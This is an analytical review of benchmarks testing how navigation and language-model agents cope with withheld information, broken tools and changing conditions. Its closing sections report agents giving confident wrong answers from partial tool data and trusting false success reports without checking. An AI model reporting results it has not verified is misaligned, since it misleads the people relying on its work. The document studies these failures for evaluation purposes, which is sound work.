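AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2022* (2022) announced that the organisers were retiring PointNav, though the evaluation server stayed open. They considered the test solved, according to Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*. The 2021 winner had an SPL of 74% and a success rate of 96%, close to the 76% and 99% that an agent with an exact position sensor could reach at most.

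Other sources imply different ceilings for version 2.

| Source | What it measured | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Their agent with exact position | 97% | 71% |
| Deitke and colleagues | An unspecified agent with exact position | 99% | 76% |
| Partsey and colleagues | Their agent with exact position | 99.8% | 79.8% |
| Partsey and colleagues | A planner with the true map | 98.6% | 84.5% |

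The first and third figures are scores of particular trained agents, and a better agent could score higher. Deitke and colleagues do not explain how they obtained their figure or which buildings they used. The figure may come from the test set, where Partsey and colleagues' SPL was about 3 points lower than on the validation set.

The planner's score is the best available estimate. At every step, the planner uses the true map to find the short sequence of turns and forward moves that brings it closest to the goal, carries out the first action, and plans again from wherever it ends up. Its SPL is still well below 100% because the metric compares its path with the shortest one, which usually runs close to walls and corners. A small error there causes a collision, and the robot has to back off and go around.

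The 84.5% figure is not a strict limit, because the planner looks only a short way ahead and succeeded slightly less often than Partsey and colleagues' learned agent. A planner that kept a little farther from the walls might do better. But an ordinary agent has no map, and even a skilled one will sometimes explore the wrong corridor. The best achievable SPL without a map or a position sensor is at least the 76.6% that Partsey and colleagues' agent scored on the validation set, and probably not far above 84.5%.

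The choice of ceiling decides whether the test looks finished. Against Deitke and colleagues' figure, the 2021 winner was 2 points short, while against the planner Partsey and colleagues' agent was 8 points short. It also failed 4% of the time on the validation set, compared with 0.2% when it had the exact sensor. Partsey and colleagues write that they have not "solved" the task, and their agent stopped close enough to the goal in only one of nine trials on a physical robot. (Dhruv Batra and Oleksandr Maksymets are authors of both papers.)

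In the organisers' remaining challenge in 2022, agents had to find an object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar building. They again had an exact position sensor, and their cameras had no added noise. The task was hard, with a best success rate of 65%, but it no longer tested the ability that had distinguished stronger agents from weaker ones in version 2.

### Dirty lenses and broken motors

*RobustNav* tests agents trained under nearly ideal conditions on faults they did not encounter in training. Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) ran 1,100 PointNav episodes for each fault in simulated apartments. All the agents kept their exact position sensor. Some also had a colour camera, and others had both a colour camera and a depth camera, which the faults did not affect.

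| Fault | Success, colour only | Success, colour and clean depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Random error in every move | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Steady drift to one side | 95.7% | 93.4% |
| Dim light | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Camera out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Field of view halved | 42.5% | 89.1% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% |
| Robot can't turn one way | 20.6% | 20.6% |

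The random movement errors are large, with a standard deviation of 10 cm on a 25 cm step and 10° on a 30° turn. They still lower scores by only a few points, which agrees with the Habitat results. An agent that always has access to its position can correct its course.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues class the broken motor with the movement faults, but its effect is deterministic rather than noisy. One direction of turning fails for the whole episode, so the agent can predict the result of each action once it knows about the fault. The agent starts without this fact about its own body, but could discover it from a single failed turn. It could then replace each 30° right turn with eleven 30° left turns. That takes longer, but many routes should still fit within the 300-step limit. The low score therefore mainly reflects a failure to notice the fault and adapt, as in Ghosh and colleagues' clothing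 experiment.

A camera fault such as a dirty lens can both hide part of the scene and produce images unlike any in training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the colour-only agents about 166,000 steps of further training with each of four camera faults. Success rose from 34% to 92% with a dirty lens, and from 76% to 97% with an unfocused camera. Most of the information the agents needed was still in these images, but they had not learned to use it. With half the field of view, success recovered only to 73%, which suggests that this fault hides more of the information they need or takes longer to learn to handle. The extra training took place in the test environment, so these scores may somewhat overstate the recovery.

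A test on still photographs would have predicted these results poorly. The type of network the agents used for vision recognised 20% of objects in photographs with simulated dirt and only 9% in unfocused ones, but dirt harmed navigation far more than poor focus did.

The importance of a hidden position also depends on the goal. In a second task, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the agent find a type of object without a position sensor. The colour-only agent succeeded in 31% of normal episodes and in 30–33% of episodes with movement errors, apart from the broken motor. An agent looking for a television can recognise it on arrival and does not need to know its own coordinates. Camera faults cut the colour-only agent's success to between 5% and 11%.

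### Following instructions without a graph

In vision-and-language navigation, the agent receives directions in words, such as to go down the hall, turn left at a desk and stop by the kettle. The original version uses panoramic photographs taken at about 117 points in each building. The agent jumps between neighbouring points, which are connected in a graph and are 2.25 metres apart on average. A typical route takes four to six jumps.

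In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) identify three things this design gives the agent: knowledge of where it can walk, even in a new building; jumps that always succeed, even when there are obstacles in the way; and its exact position and heading at all times. They rebuilt the task in continuous space as VLN-CE, where the agent moves 25 cm or turns 15° at a time, sees only what is in front of it, and is not told its position. The same routes take about 56 actions in VLN-CE.

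Their best agent succeeded in 32% of episodes in new buildings. To compare it with agents built for the graph, they converted its paths into sequences of jumps and submitted them to the original task's leaderboard. Its SPL was 21%, compared with 38% for an agent with a similar design and about 47% for the best agent. They suggest that the graph may have inflated earlier results.

The real gap is smaller than it appears from these figures. About a fifth of the original routes are impossible in the continuous buildings, often because of holes in the scans, and the conversion loses some successful paths. Krantz and colleagues estimate that the two problems together lower the score by about 10 points. Adding those points back leaves a gap of roughly 7 points to the similar agent and 16 to the best.

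Simple agents give more direct evidence of how much the graph helps. One that picks a random direction and keeps going succeeds 16% of the time on the graph but only 3% in continuous space, where it gets stuck on furniture. The comparison is not exact, but neither version of the agent looks at anything or reads the instruction. Some shortcuts remain in continuous space. A basic trained agent succeeded in 20% of episodes with the instruction and 17% without it, so most of its success came from learning where routes tend to go.

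VLN-CE adds no random movement errors, so noise can't explain the lower scores. But it also hides the agent's position and the graph, narrows the view, and makes each route take ten times as many steps. Krantz and colleagues did not undo these changes one at a time, whereas Partsey and colleagues restored the position sensor by itself. The extra steps alone could account for much of the drop in scores. An agent that makes the right choice 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would complete 77% of five-step routes and 6% of 56-step ones, even if it saw everything.

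## Language-model agents when information is withheld

Researchers can change what a language-model agent knows without changing the rest of the task, which Krantz and colleagues could not do when they rebuilt instruction-following in continuous space. An agent that starts without a fact can fail in three ways, which produce the same score but need different remedies. It may not notice that anything is missing, notice but not look for the fact, or obtain the fact but not use it.

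### One instruction spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces called shards. One instruction is a school arithmetic problem that asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The split version first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, then how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he needs, and finally how fast they melt. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will probably give three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

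A second language model plays the user. It is given all the shards and reveals at most one per message, choosing the one that best fits the conversation, so the assistant can elicit a relevant shard by asking a good question. The assistant is not told that more information will follow. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the shards run out.

In one control condition, the model received the original instruction in a single message. In the other, it received all the shards as a bulleted list in a single message, to test whether the rewording itself does harm. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models kept 95% of their original-instruction score with the bulleted list and 61% with the split instruction. The table gives the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the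 strongest models in the experiment.

| Task | Original instruction | Bulleted list | Split over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of many documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

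Nearly all of the loss between the last two columns comes from the models themselves, because the best achievable score barely changes. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues explain that a conversation is scored by its best answer, so the assistant gets several attempts, while the single-message conditions allow only one. An ideal assistant could work out a new answer after every message and do at least as well as with the list. Mistakes by the simulated user explain little of the loss, since they put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations that people checked.

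### Lower ability or less reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, roughly how well it does in a good run. Its unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points. They conclude that the loss comes mainly from unreliability.

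The division between aptitude and unreliability is less informative than it looks, because four of the six tasks are pass or fail. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem drops from 100% to 60%. In ten runs it will typically succeed six times, so a good run still scores 100 but a bad run now scores 0. Its aptitude stays the same and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, although the only change is that it fails more often. The result does show that splitting an instruction seldom makes a problem impossible for a model to solve, so a second attempt is often worthwhile.

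Reducing the randomness of the model's word choice helps only when the instruction is complete. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 18 points to 3 with the complete instruction. With the split instruction, it was still 30 points, even when the simulated user was also on the lowest setting. A one-word difference early in a conversation can change the rest of the conversation.

The number of pieces matters less than one might expect. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, splitting each one in two raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 points. But when Laban and colleagues sent a document for translation two sentences at a time, the two models they tested performed no worse. Later sentences hardly affect the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

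Models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answers. In a further condition that isolates the damage this does, the user responded to each failed split conversation by telling the model that its answers were wrong and restating every shard in a final message. GPT-4o's success rate over four tasks rose from 59% to 77%. The same list in a new conversation gave 91%, so starting a new conversation after each failure would have raised the overall rate to at least 91%. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point difference must come from what was already in the conversation.

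### Repeating the experiment with newer models

The loss has shrunk only a little since then. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. The largest improvement was in Python code, where some models lost only 10–20%.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that all five models tested did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces. Every model's performance fell by a fairly large amount on database queries and tool calls, while the drop on code and arithmetic varied more between models. Ranking the models by their performance on complete instructions did not give the same order as ranking them by the size of their drop, so a test with complete instructions is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will fall.

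Splitting a question can also leave an agent with less information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) splits questions that require several facts over a conversation, and tests agents with and without a search tool. Search improved the answers, but every search method still did worse on split questions than on full ones, partly because a query drawn from a conversation finds different documents from one drawn from the full question, even if the content is the same. Making better use of the conversation won't help if the search missed the right document.

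A model whose score drops little over a conversation is not necessarily skilled. In *ToolTurns* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points between opening requests and second follow-ups, but it started at 57.6%, while Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. These figures don't measure how much withholding information lowers scores, because the follow-ups are different requests and the model that grades them does not see the tool results from earlier requests.

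### Guiding a customer who holds the phone

In the split-instruction experiment, the user eventually volunteers the missing facts. A support technician has to ask for them, and often has to ask the customer to do the repair as well. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with 114 telephone-support tasks. The agent can look up and change customer records. A language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone, using 15 tools that read the phone's state and 15 that change it. Neither sees the other's tools or what those tools return.

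In one task, a customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The published example runs as follows:

1. The agent asks for the customer's phone number and looks up the account.
2. It asks whether airplane mode is on and whether the phone shows any signal bars.
3. The customer runs a status check, which shows that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid. The customer answers only the questions the agent asked, so the agent does not hear about the SIM card.
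4. The agent tells the customer to turn airplane mode off, but there is still no signal.
5. The agent asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells the customer to take it out and put it back. The signal returns.

Barres and colleagues compare this with a mode that has no customer. The agent starts with a written ticket describing the problem and operates the phone itself. In the same task, it runs the same status check, sees both faults in one reading, and fixes them.

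GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of the tasks with a customer and about 52% without one. For o4-mini, an early reasoning model, the figures were 42% and about 67%. The gap has several causes, because removing the customer gives the agent a clear description of the problem, a direct view of the phone and direct control over it. Both models also did better with a customer when they were given the correct list of actions, so part of their difficulty was in working out the repair. Repairs that took more than seven actions were hard with or without a customer. Success with a customer was close to zero, and the advantage of working alone shrank from 30–40 percentage points to less than 20.

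The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Annotators read 50 of the telephone-support conversations and found three in which the customer made success impossible, for example by contradicting the goal. If such errors occur at random, removing them would raise GPT-4.1's score from 34% to only about 36%, so they explain little of the 18-point gap. They matter more in the benchmark's older shopping and airline tasks, where customer errors made success impossible in 12–13% of conversations, so even a perfect agent would score below 90%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telephone support to the simulated phone, because the customer can look up facts on it and has less to invent.

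Newer models have closed most of the gap. OpenAI reported a score of 96.7% on the telephone-support tasks when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Even if GPT-5 would score 100% without a customer, having to guide one lowers its score by only about 3 points. (The score also suggests that fatal errors by the customer are rarer than three in 50.) By contrast, GPT-5 and its successors still showed large losses on split instructions. One likely reason for the difference is that the support agent receives a manual that lists what to check for each kind of fault, so it doesn't have to realise by itself that something is missing.

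### Tools that report success and omit the side effects

In office software, an agent may not be able to observe all the effects of its actions. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built on ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and computer faults. The test has 234 tasks, more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. A change to one record can trigger changes to others, which the agent does not see. Gupta and colleagues found that leading models consistently failed to predict these side effects and broke constraints without detecting it.

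*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. The tool reports success, but a hidden rule also changes the equipment's priority. Transferring the equipment later then breaks company policy, although the transfer looks harmless to the agent.

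Gao and colleagues tested whether a better harness helps. A harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory and tools. Theirs, E-Ledger, checks every action against the written policies before running it, and keeps a record of what the agent has learned about the current state. It also has a place for hidden rules, which is empty at first. To fill it, a procedure called WorldAbduct goes through practice runs:

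1. It looks for changes that no tool reported.
2. It proposes an earlier action that could have caused each one.
3. It tests the proposal in a fresh copy of the system, and keeps the rule only if the evidence supports it.

In one case, the procedure's first hypothesis was that the system automatically raises costs that exceed $10,000. Trials with smaller amounts disproved this and showed that the system alters the cost when an agent creates a record, whatever the amount. Of the 54 rules the procedure kept across four models, 49 were fully correct, and the other five described the mechanism correctly but were incomplete about when it applies.

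The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed without breaking a policy. The plain loop is ReAct, in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. MemoHarness also improves the same harness from practice runs, but it does not test hidden rules.

| Model | Plain loop | E-Ledger, no practice | E-Ledger with MemoHarness | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
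| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 25% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 65% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

The record of the current state and the policy checks helped three of the four models little until practice had improved the harness. A check can't catch a violation if the record it relies on is out of date. When Gao and colleagues removed the learned rules from GLM-5.3-Flash's finished harness, the model's score fell from 75% to 40%. Removing the record lowered the score only to 65%, and removing the policy checks lowered it only to 70%.

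These results come from 20 test tasks, so each task is worth 5 points. WorldAbduct solved 6 to 11 more tasks than the plain loop, which is a substantial gain, but only one to three more than MemoHarness. The test tasks were also new variants of the ten types used for practice, and the same rules probably applied to them.

The comparison measures the value of knowing the rules more than how well the models reason. An agent in the plain loop has had no practice, so it can't be expected to know a hidden rule when it first encounters one. It could look for side effects after each action, but WorldAbduct needed 13–19 actions on average to check a single rule, and by then the agent may already have broken a policy. The best score achievable without practice is unknown and may be well below 80%.

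### Telling the three failures apart

An evaluator can separate the failures by helping the agent in stages, first warning it that something may be missing and then giving it the missing fact. If the warning is enough, the agent's problem was noticing that information was missing. If the agent succeeds only after it gets the fact, it isn't seeking information effectively. If it still fails with the fact, the problem is using the information.

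Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, come closest to running this whole sequence. They wrote five small text-based tasks, each with a basic version and at least one altered version. In the altered versions, for example, a robot arm always lands a fixed distance from where the agent sends it, or a command to go left moves a robot right. Fang and Ke describe such changes as noise, but the changes stay constant, like the broken motor in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, so a few trial moves would reveal them.

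InfoSeeker prompts a language model to test its assumptions and summarise what it found before making each plan. The table compares InfoSeeker's success rates on the altered tasks with those of four planners that revise their plans after something goes wrong.

| What the agent doesn't know | Gemini Flash 2.0: best other planner | Gemini Flash 2.0: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other planner | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
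|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm is off by a fixed distance | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot's controls work in reverse | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint container may be dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Paint tubes may have wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Contents of the inventory, one stack of blocks | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Contents of the inventory, several stacks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

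The 74-point gain reported in the abstract comes from one task with one model. Across the six rows, InfoSeeker leads the best other planner by an average of 28 points with Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11 with GPT-4o. It did worse than the best alternative with both models when there were several stacks, and much worse with GPT-4o.

Fang and Ke used the task with one stack of blocks to find out which part of InfoSeeker's method matters. They first gave the other planners the same description of the uncertainty that InfoSeeker receives. Their success rates rose by only 4–12 percentage points, to 28% at best, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker, so failing to notice the uncertainty was not the main problem.

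They then added the parts of the method one at a time to a basic planner, which had a 42% success rate after 310 actions. Asking it to draw lessons from its earlier attempts made little difference, but asking it to seek information raised success to 82%. With both additions, it reached 72% after 135 actions, about half as many as it needed with seeking alone. The basic planner therefore failed mainly because it didn't seek information, and help with using what it found mostly reduced the number of actions it needed.

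Both models are old, and a current model may well test its assumptions without being prompted to. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

In the split-instruction experiment, by contrast, the main failure was in using information that the model already had. The experiment can't reveal a failure to seek information, because the user supplies every shard whether or not the model asks. Laban and colleagues report that warning the model that the conversation might be incomplete improved scores by only about 1%. Restating all the facts still left a large loss in performance.

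An agent can also fail to use a fact because its harness has dropped it from the prompt. In Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues' *ASK in the Dark* (2026), a small language model advises a robot that must cross four rooms in a grid world and sees only the squares nearby. When the prompt contained only the current view, the robot succeeded 54–55% of the time, hardly better than the 53% without advice. When the prompt also included a map of the squares the robot had already seen and a list of its past moves, it succeeded 70% of the time with the smaller of two advisers.

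The other comparisons are less able to separate the causes of failure. In τ²-bench, removing the customer gives the agent both the missing facts and the controls. The comparison therefore can't distinguish an agent that never thought to ask about the SIM card from one that asked and then gave a confusing instruction. Gao and colleagues' learned rules give the agent the missing knowledge directly. This shows that the knowledge matters, but not whether the agent without the rules failed to suspect a side effect or failed to check for one.

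*MIRAGE* (2026) tests how assistants use evidence from earlier conversations. It separately scores whether a model claims it can answer a question and whether its answer is correct and supported by the evidence. GPT-5 rarely claimed to have an answer it could not support. As the state of the conversation changed, GPT-5 stayed correct on 76 of 100 questions, while several smaller open models became much less accurate.

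## Language-model agents when tools fail and conditions change

An agent that starts with every fact it needs can still fail if a tool breaks or returns wrong data, or if the situation changes before it finishes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka put many such problems into one grid game and concluded that language models cope with them much worse than with ordinary tasks. Their experiment is too small to support several of their conclusions. Other researchers have run the same tasks with and without added faults, and their results are more reliable.

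### The grid game

The agent has 200 steps to collect three keys and open a door. At each step it sees the five-by-five block of squares around it, its energy, its recent actions and a log of notable events. It can move, scan a wider area, interact with the square in front of it, or measure nearby latent squares, whose contents the game decides only then. Scanning, measuring and interacting cost energy. Several things make the task harder:

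- **Hidden rules.** Interacting with a "rule tile" produces a key half the time if the agent has plenty of energy. If its energy is low and a hazard is nearby, it gets another hazard. The prompt lists the possible results (a key, a hazard or an empty square) but not the conditions or the odds.
- **Misread tiles.** The view shows some squares wrongly, at a rate that varies between episodes from 0 to 20%.
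- **Slips.** Moves fail up to 10% of the time, and more often when energy is low.
- **Changes in the world.** Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game teleports the agent to a fixed landing pad.
- **Drift.** Every 100 steps the agent's own abilities change. For example, it may slip more often or pay more energy to scan.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran five models on 50 random maps of each size with all of these active. Qwen3 ran without extended reasoning.

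| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | All 150 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The best achievable score is unknown and may be well below 100%. By default the game places two keys on the map, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a latent square. If a map has two rule tiles and no latent squares, even an agent that knows the rules gets a third key only 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²).

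The limited view can't explain much of the failure on the smallest grid. Walls fill the border, and an agent on any of the four central squares can see the entire four-by-four interior. Memory may matter more, since the prompt includes recent actions and events but no map of what the agent saw earlier. Such a map, together with a list of past moves, helped the robot in Monteiro and colleagues' grid world.

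Other parts of the game tested less than their descriptions suggest. The agent can read in the log when a move has slipped or the environment has shifted, so it doesn't have to detect these changes itself. Drift probably affected few of the wins, since the four stronger models needed only 23 to 85 steps on average when they won.

### What 50 episodes can show

A success rate of 40% over 50 episodes has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. Two models need to differ by about 19 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The leading model changed with grid size, but its lead over the runner-up was only 2, 2 and 6 points.

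The four stronger models allow 18 pairwise comparisons on grids of the same size. Only one shows a gap of at least 19 points (Gemini 3 Flash over GPT-5 mini on the 8×8 grid), which is about what chance would produce if the models were equally good. A map-by-map comparison could be more sensitive if all the models played the same maps, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report one. Their results show that Qwen3 did far worse than the others, but not that rankings depend on grid size.

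They also report that performance falls as the grid grows. The four stronger models together won 45% of episodes on the smallest grid, 33% on the middle one and 32% on the largest. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did better on the largest grid than on the middle one.

The study has no large run of the same models with the perturbations switched off, so it lacks the comparison needed to support its main conclusion that there is a large gap between ordinary task-solving and robustness. The closest substitute is the zero setting in each single-factor test, which has five episodes per model.

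### Noise and teleports that seemed to help

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested one perturbation at a time, varying its strength. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with moderate noise than with none, and GPT-5.2 won almost every game when teleported every 10 steps. The researchers suggest that noise can help agents adapt and that teleports let them explore without using moves.

Chance could easily produce these patterns. If a model's true success rate is 60% at every setting, two sets of five episodes will differ by 40 percentage points or more a third of the time, and all five episodes in a set will succeed 8% of the time. With four models, four factors and several settings of each, a few striking peaks are likely even if the perturbations have no effect.

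The explanation for teleports is plausible, because a teleport can free an agent that is moving in circles. The explanation for noise is weaker, because the study cited to support it concerns random variation inside a neural network's computations, not misread observations. Misread tiles can't raise an ideal agent's score, though they might prompt a flawed agent to check more often.

GPT-5 mini did best on maps with the most latent squares, and it used the measuring action more often as their number increased, from zero to 2.6 times per episode. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka infer that obvious uncertainty prompts the model to investigate. But latent squares can turn into keys, so adding them may simply make the third key easier to find.

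### Disabling the first tool an agent tries

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which every task can still be completed after a fault. The test has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions that look up information. The agent searches for suitable functions and writes code to call them. Every question has at least two separate solutions, such as one function that answers it directly and a chain of functions that gives the same result. In the faulty condition, the first relevant function the agent calls returns a message that it is unavailable, with an instruction to try another.

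| Model | No fault | First function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 23% |

An ideal agent would score the same in both conditions, so the losses of 19 to 30 points reflect the agents' own weaknesses. The ranking changed little. Gemini came first and Llama 3.1 last in both conditions, and the gaps between the other three were small.

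The agents' main difficulty was finding another function. When the prompt listed only the three functions needed for the two solutions, the fault lowered Qwen's score only slightly. When it listed 81 functions, Qwen's score with the fault fell below 40%. In the full test, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results in 53–66% of failures. These models are old, and Wang, Hager and colleagues did not include reasoning models in the main comparison.

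### Web pages that fail to load

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between web agents and the sites they visit. The proxy can delay a page and replace it with a connection error, or return a server error. In both cases, agents are expected to refresh the page. The comparison runs used the same proxy without faults, and all the agents used GPT-4o. Kara and colleagues then repeated the tests with a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

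| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12% | 4% | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| REAL, copies of popular sites | 17% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebVoyager, the instruction removed nearly all the loss. The agent could already recover from the fault but usually didn't try the right action. On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent often declared the task impossible and stopped. The instruction removed less than half of the loss there.

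Agents scored low on the other two benchmarks even without faults, which limits what those benchmarks can show. GPT-4o completed only 19 of REAL's 112 tasks under normal conditions. Kara and colleagues also tested two open models on REAL, but the results for these three models tell us little about current web agents.

### Noisy tools in 2026

Two larger studies from 2026 inject many kinds of fault. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 model configurations on tasks sampled from existing benchmarks. Tool noise included failed calls, missing data and false or irrelevant information, while user noise included vague and contradictory instructions. On τ²-bench, the customer-service test, GPT-5.2 scored 81% without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Tool noise lowered the score of Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning from 87% to 56%, moving it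 from 6 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 5 points behind.

These drops are probably larger than ordinary faults would cause, because Wang, Chen and colleagues tuned the instructions for their noise generator to reduce a strong reference model's performance as much as possible, while requiring that the task remain solvable.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected reports of real failures from 1,774 software projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They then injected faults into agent runs in the same proportions as in the reports, and paired 450 faulty runs with clean runs of the same tasks. A language-model judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.1 out of 10 in the clean runs to 3.2 in the faulty ones, even though 93% of the faulty runs still finished. A test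 that only recorded whether the agent returned an answer would have missed most of this decline in task completion.

But 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and Iannillo and colleagues did not guarantee another way to complete each task. An agent can't retrieve live data if the only tool that provides it is broken, so part of the fall probably reflects a lower maximum possible score. The researchers tested two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and found no sign that the larger one kept more of its normal score, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

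### Events that occur while the agent thinks

In most tests, the environment pauses while the agent decides what to do. *ARE* (2025) gives the example of VendingBench, a simulated business whose clock advances only when the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses the ARE software to simulate a smartphone on which messages arrive and deadlines pass while the model is still generating its next action. In one task, the agent messages colleagues to ask who will order a cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

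Froger and colleagues reran the time-sensitive tasks without counting the model's thinking time. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 0% to 34%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8% to 27%. This reversed the order of the two models, which is much stronger evidence that conditions affect rankings than any result from the grid game. With thinking time counted, GPT-5 did worse on these tasks the more it reasoned, scoring 5% at its minimal setting, 2% at low and 0% at high. On tasks that mainly required a long series of correct actions, its scores at the same settings rose from 32% to 53% to 69%.

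These results depend on how fast a provider runs its model, so they may change even if the model stays the same. Some tasks also require several actions at almost the same moment, which the standard harness can't perform because it makes one call at a time.

A separate part of Gaia2 adds tool failures and distractions such as spam. GPT-5 (high) scored 35% on this part, but Froger and colleagues give no score for the same tasks without the failures and distractions. The nearest comparison is the model's average of 48% across the five main groups of tasks, so the loss may be about 13 points. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in these experiments.

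### Failing to notice a fault

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied what agents do after a fault by giving four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services. They injected nine types of fault across 2,100 runs. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

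The table shows results for six of the faults, averaged over the models.

| Fault | Correct answer | Confident wrong answer | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Garbled output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Locked database | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

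Incomplete data is dangerous because it looks like a normal result. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by injecting a fault at the same point in each task and varying only what the tool returned. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. *AgentCheck* (2026) lets developers make a similar comparison by holding every tool response constant except one.

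Instructing the agent never to invent values reduced the overall rate of confident wrong answers from 17% to 14%, but didn't help when data was incomplete, probably because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't detected. Removing the model's written reasoning raised the overall rate to 26%, which suggests that reasoning helps it detect problems.

Of the two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 68% of faulty runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 63%, but Haiku gave confident wrong answers more than three times as often (19% against 5.5%). This important difference would not have been visible from success rates alone.

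Newer models can also miss faults. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used airline and retail tasks that each model had first completed without a fault. In one experiment, the tool moved a passenger's return flight to a date before the outbound flight. The agent relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs, although the correct outbound date was in the same message.

In another experiment, the tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report only once. GPT-5.6 Terra relied on the report in all 25 of its runs and usually checked the reservation only afterwards.

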